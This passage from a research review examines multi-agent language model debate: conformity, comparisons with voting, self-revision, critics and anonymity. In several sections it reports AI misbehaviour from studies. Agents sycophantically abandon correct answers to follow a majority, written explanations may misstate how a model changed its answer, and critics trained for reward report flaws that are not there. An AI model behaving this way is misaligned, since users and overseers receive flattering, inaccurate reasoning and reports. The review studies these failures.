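But strong agents also have less to gain from a round, as the three-agent example showed. Kim and colleagues (2026), whose work Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviews, found that on tasks with tools, the benefit of using several agents levelled off when a single agent solved about 45% of the tasks. Those agents coordinated their work instead of debating, so the figure may not apply to debate. Larger models also seem no less likely to conform. In a preliminary test with the larger Qwen2.5-32B, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that agents adopted the group's most common answer 95.4% of the time, the highest rate in their study.

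## Why do language models end up agreeing?

Models in a debate end up agreeing mostly because those in the minority adopt the majority's answer. Much of this resembles sensible use of other opinions, except that the models seem to count answers from near-identical copies of the same model as independent evidence. Direct tests give less support to the most popular explanation, which is that models are trained to please users.

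### What debate does to a group

Batra and colleagues tested three open models of about 8 to 10 billion parameters on 2,400 questions, split equally among knowledge and reasoning, moral and political judgment, and safety, such as when to refuse a request. Three copies of the same model answered each question, then revised their answers over three rounds, either in a debate or in a reflection control.

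The first two rows of this table cover multiple-choice questions that had a reference answer and on which every reply was readable.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain of debate over a vote on the first answers (points) | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Rise in wrong unanimity, debate over reflection (points) | 3.1 | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| Share of 2–1 splits ending in unanimity that the first majority won | 76% | 73% | 83% |
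| Disputed questions with a unanimous answer after 12 rounds of debate | 98.9% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| The same after 12 rounds of reflection | 36.8% | 35.9% | 35.4% |

Llama's small gain could be due to chance. It also combines a rise in accuracy on safety questions, from 73.9% to 78.1%, with a fall on knowledge questions, from 75.7% to 71.6%.

Qwen's debating groups got 10.8% of the questions wrong and were unanimously wrong on 9.8%, so about nine in ten of their mistakes had no split vote to signal a possible error. The rise in wrong unanimity does not mean that debating groups were wrong more often than a vote.

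When the first majority was wrong, all three copies ended the debate giving that wrong answer 76% of the time for both Qwen and Llama. Under reflection, this happened 54% of the time for Qwen and 43% for Llama.

Groups that ended unanimously wrong had not overturned their first majority noticeably more often than groups that ended unanimously right. With Qwen, the first majority won in 76% of both. Gemma's two figures were nearly equal. With Llama, the first majority won in 64% of the groups that ended right and 80% of those that ended wrong, so upsets were more common in the groups that ended right.

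The researchers also ran 600 of the questions for twelve rounds. On questions the copies initially disagreed on, three debaters were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 effective independent voters after the twelfth round, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 under reflection. Debating groups were unanimously wrong on 40–57% of these questions, depending on the model, and reflecting groups on 9–21%. These last figures are rough because they rest on only about 45 groups.

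### The new answer often comes before the reasoning

To find out when an agent settles on a new answer, Batra and colleagues took replies in which an agent had switched answers and cut them off before the first word of reasoning. They then added the opening words of the final-answer line, so that the model had to answer immediately, and compared its most likely answer with the one in the original reply.

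After reading other agents' replies, Qwen already favoured its eventual new answer in 65.4% of these cases, compared with 22.3% when it had changed its answer while reflecting alone. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. Agents that kept their answers gave the same answer under this test 97–99% of the time.

Two further tests on Qwen replaced the reasoning with other text. A neutral sentence, repeated to the same length, left the gap between debate and reflection intact, so the amount of text did not cause the gap. Using the model's reasoning about a different question shrank the gap from 43 points to under 5, mostly because the match rate under reflection rose from 22.3% to 48.0%. This may be because unrelated reasoning makes a model less likely to keep its previous answer.

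An agent that switches its answer early may still be responding to a good argument, because the other agents' replies contain complete arguments that a model may process while reading. But the explanation the agent then writes may not reflect how it reached its new answer, so even a transcript full of reasons is weak evidence that those reasons changed any agent's answer.

### Whose words carry weight?

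Batra and colleagues measured a message's influence by how much it raised the odds that the agent reading it would give the other agent's answer rather than repeat its own. For Qwen, seeing only the other agents' final answers multiplied these odds by about 1.8 on average, while seeing their reasoning without the final-answer line multiplied them by about 3.7. Measured on a logarithmic scale, reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined influence. The share was 60% for Gemma, and between 66% and 70% for all three models on moral and political questions. However, reasoning usually reveals the answer it supports, so some of its share may be due to the answer.

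The source of a message also mattered. In one test, the researchers swapped labels without changing the wording, so that another agent's reply appeared as the reader's own previous reply. In another, they described the other agent as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions.

| Average change in the odds of the answer in the message | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
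|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling the text as the reader's own | ×2.1 | ×3.0 | ×3.7 |
| Strong instead of poor track record | ×1.8 | ×2.4 | ×6.7 |
| Professor instead of member of the public | ×1.1 | ×1.0 | ×2.2 |

Moving a reply to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect. An agent described as a professor with a poor record had less influence than one with no description, so the models responded to stated reliability more than to rank. Credentials may count for more when a whole group has them. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), conformity to a wrong majority with credentials stayed high regardless of the standing the researchers gave the model itself.

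The last experiment examined how this influence passes through a model. Models use attention to draw on earlier text when computing the next word. Blocking all attention to the disagreeing agents' messages removed their whole effect in Llama and Gemma but only 80% of it in Qwen. Most of Qwen's layers instead carry earlier text forward in a running memory, which the block could not affect.

### Agreeing in words

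The near-total agreement in these debates seems to conflict with Qian's results. Qian had three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, debate questions from an international survey on political and social issues. Friendly or hostile instructions greatly changed how much agreement the models declared, yet over 90% of final choices matched the first ones.

The agreement that models declared usually matched what they wrote, as a separate model that read only the replies gave them the same agreement rating in 82–92% of cases. Declared agreement also predicted switches in one situation, when another member had objected to a model's position. Models that strongly agreed with the objection switched options every time in groups from a single model family and 55% of the time in mixed groups. Models that leaned towards disagreeing with it switched at most 3.1% of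 the time.

A model could also agree less strongly with its own argument without changing its choice. After an objection, Qwen3.8-27B went from completely agreeing with its earlier statement to mostly agreeing in 46 of 55 cases, while the probability it gave to its chosen option barely changed.

Models can conform on opinions as well as facts. Batra and colleagues found the largest rises in unanimity on questions of value, even though another agent's answer to such a question is evidence only about that agent, not about the truth as it would be on a factual question. Compared with reflection, debate made groups of Qwen3.5-9B unanimous 37 percentage points more often on moral trade-offs and 34 points more often on public policy.

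The format may explain more of the difference. Qian's models responded to one contribution at a time, restating their own positions each time, while each of Batra's agents read both other replies at once and could be outnumbered. Qian's models were also newer and mostly larger. The 90% figure depends partly on how often members disagreed in the first place, since a member that agreed with the others from the start had no reason to switch.

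### Right answers lost, wrong answers corrected

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran debates in ten groups of three agents, using various combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They tested each group on three benchmarks. After two rounds of debate, the group was less accurate than a vote over its first answers in 21 of the 30 cases, including all ten on common-sense questions. Agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right.

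Such counts make agents' judgment look worse than it is, because agents that are usually right have more right answers to lose. If 80 of 100 answers are right and agents change one in ten of each kind, they lose eight right answers and correct at most two wrong ones, even though they were equally willing to change both. The experiment also had no control in which agents reconsidered their answers alone, so they might have abandoned some of the right answers without any debate. In the study by Hao and colleagues, models changed more than a third of their answers when they reconsidered alone.

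Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, measured conformity rates, which are more informative than counts, in 23 open models. They told each model that several others had all given a different answer, and they scripted those answers to make the group right or wrong.

| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Hard science (GPQA) | Recall of facts (SimpleQA) |
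|---|---|---|---|
| Model was wrong and adopted the group's right answer | 59.6% | 70.0% | 94.3% |
| Model was right and adopted the group's wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

The models followed the group more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they were not copying blindly. But this difference was smaller on hard science and recall questions, where the models were less able to check an answer themselves.

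*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter measure. It included only questions on which agents disagreed and at least one was right, and counted a debate as a failure unless all the agents ended up agreeing on the right answer. With two agents, 80–86% of debates on common-sense questions failed. With three agents, the failure rate was 43–52%. Two agents that settled each dispute by tossing a coin would fail only half the time, but this comparison is not quite fair because the measure also counts debates that ended in disagreement as failures.

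Yao and colleagues blame sycophancy, by which they mean agreeing for the sake of harmony. Agents that more often abandoned right answers also scored higher for echoing others, with a correlation of 0.90. But the model that gave these scores was told to look for agents that changed their replies to match others without independent reasoning. The two measures therefore overlap, and the high correlation between them is weak evidence about the cause.

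### What can one correct dissenter do?

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, tested how much one correct argument helps a model keep its right answer when other models argue for a wrong one. They chose humanities questions to which Llama-3.1-8B gave the right answer with more than 80% probability, then showed it arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer. It switched to the wrong answer on 75.75% of the questions. When one of the three argued for the right answer instead, it switched on 5.25%.

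This change both added a model with the right answer and removed one with a wrong answer, but a version with four other models separates these effects. Llama gave in on 80.25% of questions when all four were wrong, but on only 12.75% when three were wrong and one was right. Three wrong models had far less influence when another model contradicted them. A dissenter that stated the right answer without an argument provided 80–90% of the benefit.

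Llama gave in more often when the prompt presented the same messages as its own earlier replies. It gave in on 97.75% of questions when there was no dissenter and 24.5% when there was one. This fits Batra and colleagues' finding that models give extra weight to text labelled as their own.

These figures come from an artificial setup in which the researchers forced the model to answer immediately and judged from its internal activity, not a full written reply, whether it had given in. In the larger test by Hussain and Nielbo, a correct dissenter reduced conformity by only 7.5 points on exam questions and 16 points on recall. In one setting of *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), where six agents put pressure on a seventh, a lone dissenter increased conformity.

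The dissenter also has to be right. When Hussain and Nielbo tried a "devil's advocate" method that adds a different wrong answer, models kept their right answers barely more often than before. A designer who does not know the answer cannot appoint a correct dissenter, so the practical use of these results is to keep existing disagreement from disappearing too soon.

### Do models agree because training taught them to please?

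Developers train chat models on human ratings, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People tend to rate agreeable replies highly, so many researchers, including Bertalanič and Fortuna, suspect that this training also makes models yield to one another.

Kumarappan and Mujoo tested the idea by comparing chat models with their base models, which had learned only to predict text. Across four model families and three ways of presenting the wrong majority, the base model adopted the majority's answer at least as often as the chat model in 10 of 12 comparisons. Later training reduced the problem for Qwen2.5-7B when the messages were presented as the model's own earlier replies. The base version adopted the majority's answer on 92.0% of questions, compared with 37.9% for the chat version.

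A base model is trained to continue text plausibly, and a text in which three speakers agree on option A will usually continue with A. This can lead the model to follow a majority without any training to please users. Training on human ratings might strengthen this tendency in some models but cannot be its origin.

Instructions have done little to reduce agents' tendency to agree. Wynn and colleagues told agents that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers, but the agents gave up right answers at least as often as before. Yao and colleagues assigned pairs of Qwen3-32B agents every combination of personas from "peacemaker" to "troublemaker", and accuracy on common-sense questions stayed between 82.0% and 83.9%.

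### Does shared training data explain it?

Copies of one model share the same misconceptions, and models from different companies were trained on much of the same text. Agents can therefore give the same wrong answer before any discussion, as Kohli's nine judges often did.

Shared training data cannot explain why agreement rises so much during debate. Agents in a reflection control have the same training data, yet in the twelve-round experiment they became unanimous on only about 36% of disputed questions. Mixing models did not reliably prevent accuracy losses either. In experiments by Wynn and colleagues, most mixed groups became less accurate on exam questions after debating. In two-agent debates run by Yao and colleagues, a Qwen–Llama pair failed to settle on the right answer to common-sense questions about as often as two copies of Qwen (80% versus 82%). Mixed groups test the effect of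 shared training data only indirectly, since different models still share much of their training text.

### Are the models simply weighing evidence?

An agent that disagrees with several others should often change its mind. Suppose it is 80% sure of its answer to a four-option question, and three other agents independently choose the same different option. Each of them is right 60% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options. Each is 4.5 times as likely to choose that option if the option is right (60%) as if the first agent's answer is right (13.3%). Together, their choices favour the option by 4.5³, or about 91 to 1. This outweighs the first agent's odds of 4 to 1, so it should switch.

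If the three always answer alike, however, they count as one voter and favour the option by only 4.5 to 1. An agent that was 95% sure, or 19 to 1, should give in to three independent voters but not to three copies. Agents in a debate are usually closer to copies, and after the first round their answers also depend on one another. An agent that treats each repetition as new evidence will agree too readily, even if it weighs everything else correctly.

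Several findings fit this account. In tests by Hussain and Nielbo, one wrong voice overturned 11.2% of correct answers to exam questions, and a unanimous group of four overturned 22.8%. Conformity was much lower in subjects where the models were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.92 across 57 subjects. A model's size did not predict its conformity. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that the larger Qwen3.6-27B gave in to a majority 39% of the time, compared with 8% for the smaller Qwen3.5-4B.

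The account also explains why telling models to stand firm makes them accept fewer corrections. Hussain and Nielbo found that, on exam questions, the strongest published method raised the share of right answers that models kept by 7.9 points but lowered the share of corrections they accepted by 15.3 points. An instruction gives a model no new information about who is right, but working through the problem first can. In subjects such as mathematics and physics, this raised the two rates by 7.2 and 9.6 points. The rates did not both improve where the models had to recall a fact or could not complete the reasoning.

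Other results show that models weigh evidence badly in ways besides double counting. In the experiment by Kumarappan and Mujoo, three unnamed arguments for a wrong answer swayed Llama on 35.75% of questions. Adding a sentence that all three agreed raised this to 81%, although the arguments already made that plain. Deliberately nonsensical arguments swayed it on 99.75% of questions when presented as the output of a software tool. The explanation that models weigh evidence but misjudge its sources and independence therefore fits the results better than a tendency to please, but it does not explain all of them.

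### How do people compare?

People, by contrast, tend to give others' opinions too little weight. In the 2023 experiment by Bolger and colleagues, for example, participants rarely changed their answers even though most of the answers they saw disagreed with theirs. But Asch's experiments show that people can also give in to a unanimous group, even on an easy question. According to Hussain and Nielbo, Allen and Levine (1969) found that a partner who gave the participant's own answer always reduced this conformity, while a dissenter with a more extreme answer reduced it only on some questions. Models showed a similar pattern with correct and incorrect dissenters.

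Like Dalkey's holdouts, models also keep the answers they know best. On exam questions, a unanimous wrong group overturned 14.7% of the right answers that had already survived one wrong voice, and 73.4% of those that had not. This may be why debate more often produces small gains than large losses. But human holdouts usually kept their estimates until the end, so they still counted towards the median. In Batra and colleagues' twelve-round debates, an agent with a minority answer almost always won the others over or gave up its answer before the final vote.

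## When do further rounds add something a vote does not?

A vote can only choose among the answers participants have already given. A further round does better if it brings in information the first answers lacked, or if it gives more weight to the participants who are right. In human panels, students at RAND improved when the organisers added a relevant fact to the feedback, and the Pennsylvania groups improved because people with accurate estimates changed them less than the others did. Copies of one model have much the same information and tend to follow the majority, so an ordinary debate among them adds little information and gives little extra weight to those that are right.

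### Varied first answers and stated confidence

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* tests two changes to the standard procedure. The first makes the opening answers more varied. A program draws ten answers instead of five, then keeps the set of five that contains the most distinct answers. The second has each agent state its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, to make these numbers accurate and to teach agents to use one another's. An agent that is right 70% of the time gets the most reward by stating a confidence of 7.

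Only the second change breaks the martingale property, which keeps the expected belief in the right answer the same from round to round. The three agents each start with three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one. Suppose a confident answer adds two balls and any other answer adds one, and that 70% of right answers but only 40% of wrong ones are confident. One round then raises the expected belief in the right answer from 60% to about 62%.

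Selecting for variety makes it more likely that at least one debater starts with the right answer, but it discards information about how common each answer was. If seven of ten candidate answers are A and the other three are B, C and D, the five that enter the debate are two As and one each of the rest. A's lead over each alternative shrinks from 7–1 to 2–1, so the debaters have to recognise a good answer with less help from its popularity. The proof that variety helps doesn't settle whether this loss matters, because it assumes that more distinct answers never make success less likely.

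These are average accuracies over six benchmarks, with five agents and five rounds:

| Accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over the first answers | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Debate from varied first answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Both changes | 76.0 | 70.8 |

Together the two changes beat the vote by about two points, but they required about 30 answers per question instead of five. To test whether training without the confidence scores could account for part of the gain, the researchers trained agents only to pick out the best answer, again starting from varied answers. These agents scored 74.0% with Qwen and 70.0% with Llama, so the confidence scores added about two points for Qwen and one for Llama.

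The evidence that variety in first answers makes debate more useful is weaker. Across 26,624 questions, this variety correlated with the gain from debate at 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama. That explains less than half a percent of the differences in gain between questions.

Asking copies of one model to adopt different personas is a poor way to get variety. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, three agents with nearly identical personas scored 4.3 points lower than agents without personas on school mathematics and 7.3 points lower on common-sense questions. Agents with the most varied personas still scored 2.7 and 4.4 points lower, respectively.

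### Training models to judge what they read

In the urn model of Liu and colleagues, rounds help if the agents' private critique favours the right answer. Their training method, self-debate reinforcement learning, is meant to make it do so. A model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem. In the more successful of two versions, a program then shows the model one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, in random order, and asks it to answer again. Both first and second attempts receive a reward of +1 if right and −1 if wrong. Because the two solutions disagree, the model has to work out which, if either, is sound.

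Liu and colleagues then ran debates with five agents and one exchange on four mathematics benchmarks. After ordinary training, Qwen3-8B scored 53.6% in debate and 54.2% with a vote over the first answers. After self-debate training, it scored 61.6% in debate and 56.7% with the vote. Debate's gain over the vote was 3.5 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter one. Each comparison uses the same trained model for debate and the vote, so better first answers cannot explain the difference. On most benchmarks, accuracy rose in the early rounds and then declined, as the theory predicts.

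This is some of the best evidence that a round can add something, but the vote it is compared with has only five answers. When solutions are much longer than questions, five agents that answer twice and read one another's work process about as many tokens as 30 independent answers. Liu and colleagues also report votes over 32 answers on three of the benchmarks. These votes average 57.1% for the trained Qwen3-8B, against 52.7% for debate, and they also beat debate on average for the two smaller models. Models read tokens faster than they write them, so debate may compare better on running time. Two of the three benchmarks have only 30 questions each.

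### Do different models help?

Different models make different mistakes, so they might correct one another in debate. In the largest test, again from *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, 80 teams of three different models averaged 88.4% after three rounds of debate, while a vote over nine separate answers from the same models averaged 89.4%. Debate did add useful information, since mixed teams overturned 63.7% of their wrong first majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models, but the extra votes helped slightly more. Teams of weaker models sometimes beat their best member by ten points or more, but voting gained more than debate in those cases too (16.4 points against 13.5).

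The strength of the models on a team mattered more than their variety. Teams of three strong models averaged 93.7%, teams of three weak ones averaged 75.6%, and mixed teams scored in between.

That makes it hard to interpret the cases where a new member greatly improves a group's answers. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, gave hard competition mathematics problems to three copies of Llama-3.1-70B. When an agent changed its answer after the first exchange, the new answer was wrong 89% of the time. Replacing one copy with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, reduced that rate to 35% and raised accuracy after the last round from 42% to 71%. But gpt-oss-120b may just be better at mathematics, in which case asking it alone might have worked as well.

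A weak partner can lower accuracy. On the GSM-Hard problems, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that debates among copies of Qwen2.5-7B reached 58.8%, but debates that mixed Qwen with Llama-3.1-8B reached only 33.7%, below Llama's own 39.3%. Accuracy fell similarly when the mixed team revised without any exchange, so the debate was not the only cause. By contrast, a team of Llama and Ministral reached 62.0%, compared with 39.3% for Llama and 20.7% for Ministral separately, although cut-off replies had lowered the Ministral figure. Li and colleagues report the more usual outcome, in which a mixed group scores between the worst and the best group of identical models.

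A team may not follow its best member even when it knows who that is. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four agents a classic exercise in which the crew of a crashed spacecraft ranks 15 items by their value for survival on the Moon. One agent in each team received NASA's expert reasoning about every item. After four rounds of discussion, the teams' ranking error was 79% larger than the expert agent's own. Telling the teams which agent was the expert did not help (their error was 82% larger), whereas human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is. In the transcripts, the other agents kept proposing compromises, and teams that compromised more made larger errors.

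The models in that exercise were small ones from 2024. Pappu and colleagues also tested teams drawn from a wider pool, which ran from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on five benchmarks with 100 questions each. The paper's headline is that these teams fell 6.3–41.1% short of their potential. "Potential" here is the share of questions that at least one member got right, which counts lucky guesses. Other comparisons are kinder to discussion:

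| | Average over five benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| Vote over separate answers | 55.0 |
| Team after discussion | 60.8 |
| Best single model | 63.8 |
| Team told which agent was best on each question | 68.0 |

Discussion beat the vote on all five benchmarks. A vote counts the weakest and strongest models equally, and discussion seems to have partly corrected for this, though it also used many more tokens. A user who knew which model was best would still have done better using it alone. The result in the last row can't be achieved in practice, because identifying the best agent for each question requires an answer key.

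In open-ended work, a further round can also produce something that a vote could not have selected, such as a story that combines the strengths of several drafts. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* reports a quality score of 85.6 for debate among different models and 79.2 for voting. The results also became slightly more alike from one session to the next, so debate narrowed the range of ideas even with a mix of models.

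### Revision without an outside check

A model that reviews its own draft gets no information from outside. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that models often failed to improve their reasoning when they tried to correct it unaided. Some earlier successes had depended on access to the correct answers.

Newer results are mixed rather than uniformly bad. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open models revise their answers once on up to three benchmarks. Accuracy fell in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and benchmark. The change depends on how often the model repairs wrong answers, how often it spoils right ones, and its initial accuracy *p*:

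change in accuracy = (1 − *p*) × repair rate − *p* × spoiling rate

A model that corrects 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones gains 9 percentage points if it starts at 60% accuracy, but loses 1.5 points if it starts at 90%. As in a debate, a model that starts out more accurate has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to correct.

Llama-3.1-8B gained the most on school mathematics in that study, rising from 17.4% to 43.0% despite changing 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, the same model scored about 80% on the same benchmark on its first attempt. Much of the gain in Zhang's test may therefore have come from correcting answers the model got wrong because of a poor first prompt.

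Unaided revision works best where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on satisfiability problems, which ask for a true or false value for each variable that makes a logical formula true. Anyone can check a proposed solution by substituting its values into the formula. One revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's from 60.7% to 82.9%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On expert-level exam questions, which offer no such check, the models changed 6–9% of answers from right to wrong and 9–16% from wrong to right. The net gains were mostly small, and Stav and colleagues did not compare them with a vote.

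### What does an outside check add?

Finding a fault is much harder for models than fixing it. Lee and colleagues graded essays, legal answers and mathematics against checklists, and counted a response as successful only if it met every item. Gemini 2.5 Pro barely improved without help, but went from 29.5% to 75.8% over five turns when it could see the checklist. Claude Sonnet 3.7 went from 8.4% to 93.3% when feedback named the unmet items. But when models received feedback on only half of the items, they fixed those and made little progress on the rest. Feedback this specific nearly gives the model the marking scheme, so the results show how well models follow good criticism but provide little evidence about how a user would obtain it.

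The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) collects comparisons from arithmetic, common-sense reasoning, planning and programming. Unaided correction often made results worse, whereas outside or stronger feedback improved on the baseline in every case listed. Some of these cases stopped the revision once the answer was right, which requires knowing the answer in advance. Others used a check that a real system could run, such as a program that finds the first invalid step in a plan. Failing software tests and retrieved documents can serve the same purpose, since they give the model information that its draft did not contain.

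However, a reliable check does not automatically justify more rounds, because it also makes fresh attempts more useful. For example, a computer can verify with certainty a mathematical proof written in the language Lean. If a model has a 5% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, 64 independent attempts have a 96% chance of including a valid proof, and the checker will identify it without a vote. Further rounds spent repairing failed proofs are justified only if they do better than this.

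In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026), even 64 successive repairs of a proof had no clear advantage over fresh attempts with the same token budget. Showing a model its failed proof lowered its success rate and made it much more likely to copy the failure. For a Qwen model, adding Lean's error message made up the loss, but the failed proof and message together did no better than the message alone. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) cites other systems in which repeated repair was substantially more efficient than independent sampling, so whether repair helps may depend on the model and its training.

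Proofs in ordinary language are harder to check, and a vote doesn't help because no two proofs are the same. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check them. A model that wrote and assessed a proof in one go tended to rate it correct even when a separate checker easily found flaws, so the researchers rewarded the proof-writing model for assessing its own proofs accurately as well as for writing good ones. After this training, proofs improved steadily as the model got more chances to revise, up to eight attempts in all. The checker graded that improvement, but human experts graded the contest results, in which the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

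### Critics that report errors which are not there

A critic can also lead an author to damage a correct draft. Suppose it flags 90% of wrong drafts and 20% of correct ones. If 90 of 100 drafts are correct, it will flag 9 wrong drafts and 18 correct ones. An author that accepts every criticism would rework twice as many correct drafts as wrong ones.

Training can encourage false alarms. Shao and colleagues at first gave their checker full reward for giving a flawed proof the right mark, even if the flaws it listed did not exist. They then added a second model to check that each listed flaw was real, and the average quality score of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96. *CAPE* (2025) reports that a similar second check cut the rate of invented problems from 19% to 4%.

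A criticism that contradicts the answer key can be correct. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) examined cases where models objected to proofs that human graders had passed. Most objections from GPT-5 mini and stronger models identified serious errors that the graders had missed, while many from smaller models were unfounded.

Another safeguard is to require evidence. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), a criticism counts only if it comes with something a checker can confirm, such as a counterexample or a failing test. This filters out false alarms but does not catch errors the critic overlooks. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using AI models for research in economic theory, calls missed errors the more dangerous kind, because a flaw that author and critic share would pass unnoticed.

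### How large and how reliable are the gains?

The figures below use different baselines, which explains much of the difference in the size of the gains. Gains are largest over a model's own first answer and smallest over independent attempts that use similar compute. Specific, correct feedback from outside the models helps most reliably. Among methods that use only the models themselves, training on conflicting solutions has the best record, although a vote over enough answers still beat it.

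| What the round adds | Change in accuracy | Compared with | How reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More varied first answers | About +1 point | Vote over five answers | Weak: two small models, and twice as many first answers |
| Trained confidence scores | +1 to +2.5 points | Vote over five answers | Fair: six benchmarks, but far more computation than the vote |
| Training on conflicting solutions | +1.7 to +4.9 points | Vote over five answers from the same model | Fair: three models, but votes over 32 answers did better |
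| Different models | −1 point | Vote over as many answers from the same models | Good: 80 teams of small and medium-sized models |
| Discussion among models of unequal ability | About +6 points | Vote over separate answers | Fair: ahead on five benchmarks, but behind the best single model |
| Unaided revision | From large losses to large gains | First answer | Poor, except where answers are easy to check |
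| Feedback that names the faults | Up to +85 points | First answer | Good for capable models, if the feedback is correct |
| Error messages from a proof checker | No clear gain | Fresh attempts at the same token budget | Disputed |

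## Does it help to hide who said what?

Hiding names removes some social reasons for following others, but experiments have not shown that it makes groups more accurate. When researchers removed the labels showing language models which reply was their own, the models followed their peers much less often, but their accuracy hardly changed. Anonymity also hides track records, which can be useful evidence.

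### Why hide names?

Anonymity should guard against deference to rank, as well as against the dominant speakers who worried Dalkey. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?*, an article on Delphi studies, warns that junior panellists may defer to a senior expert whose name they know. They may also defer on an anonymous panel if they can see which institution an answer came from. People in meetings also tend to stick to opinions they have already stated, according to *Knowledge and Implementation of the New European Guide*, a survey on high blood pressure. Anonymity should make it easier for them to admit a mistake.

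Hiding who said what may reduce the pressure to agree, but people also follow others because others may know more. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes normative influence, in which people conform to meet others' expectations, from informational influence, in which they treat others' answers as evidence. Anonymity mainly weakens normative influence, since a panellist has the same good reasons to move towards the median whether or not the other estimates carry names.

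Anonymous groups still converge. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes a Delphi-like experiment in which participants saw only summaries of the group's answers but still influenced one another substantially, even on purely logical questions.

### Experiments on people

Evidence on anonymity alone is thin. Dalkey's comparisons of questionnaires with meetings, for example, also changed how people exchanged information.

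Deutsch and Gerard came closer with a version of Asch's experiment. Students matched the length of a line 36 times, and on 24 of them three other participants all gave the same wrong answer. In the face-to-face version, the three were actors who said their answers aloud. In the anonymous version, students sat behind partitions, pressed buttons and saw lights that supposedly showed the others' choices.

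| Condition | Average errors that matched the group's (out of 24) |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Face to face, own answer written down first | 1.67 |
| Anonymous | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, own answer written on a pad and later erased | 3.90 |
| Anonymous, own answer written down first | 1.37 |
| Anonymous, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.47 |

These errors fell by about a sixth when the students answered anonymously. The students also could no longer see or hear one another, so anonymity may not account for the whole drop. But many did not realise that nobody could identify their answers, and anonymity might have had a larger effect if they had.

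Writing down an answer before seeing others' answers had a much larger effect than anonymity. Delphi panels and nominal groups both begin with private written answers, so this step may explain some of the independence that people credit to anonymity.

The prize more than doubled the errors, although it rewarded accuracy. Seven of the fifteen students in that condition mentioned feeling an obligation to the group. Hiding names may therefore offer little protection when panel members feel they owe one another agreement. The experiment counted only trials on which the group was wrong, so resisting the group always reduced errors. The same resistance would lower accuracy when the group is right.

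Two later experiments compared named and anonymous groups that all communicated by computer. Connolly, Jessup and Valacich (1990) asked groups to generate ideas while a planted member made either supportive or critical comments. Anonymous groups with a critical member produced the most comments and original solutions, but average quality did not differ between conditions. Named groups with a supportive member were the most satisfied.

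The other experiment, *Anonymity and consensus in computer-supported group decision making* (2000), found that anonymity had no significant effect on how many groups reached consensus. Members of anonymous groups wrote more persuasive messages and found ways to label one another. Neither experiment shows whether anonymity helps a group find a correct answer.

### How models treat their own answers

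A standard debate prompt labels which reply is the model's own and which come from other agents. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), who had earlier proved the martingale theorem about debate, tested the effect of these labels in *When Identity Skews Debate*.

Five copies of a model answered each question, and each copy then read its own reply and one peer's. When the two replies gave different answers, the researchers recorded whether the copy adopted the peer's answer or kept its own. In the anonymous version, the prompt listed both replies in random order as opinions from agents, without identifying which one was the copy's own.

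Copies of one model are equally accurate on average. If a copy cannot tell the two replies apart, it should adopt the peer's answer as often as it keeps its own. Choi and colleagues measure the effect of the labels with an identity bias coefficient:

(adoption rate − keeping rate, with labels) − (adoption rate − keeping rate, without labels)

A positive coefficient means the labels push the model towards its peer's answer, and a negative one means they push it towards its own.

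In the urn model, suppose an agent with three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one answers correctly, then reads a peer's wrong answer. If it adds one ball for its own reply and one for the peer's, it has four balls against three, so it keeps its answer 57% of the time and switches 43% of the time. If the labels lead it to add half a ball for its own reply and one and a half for the peer's, it has three and a half of each. It is then equally likely to keep or switch, a shift of 14 percentage points in the difference, in the peer's favour.

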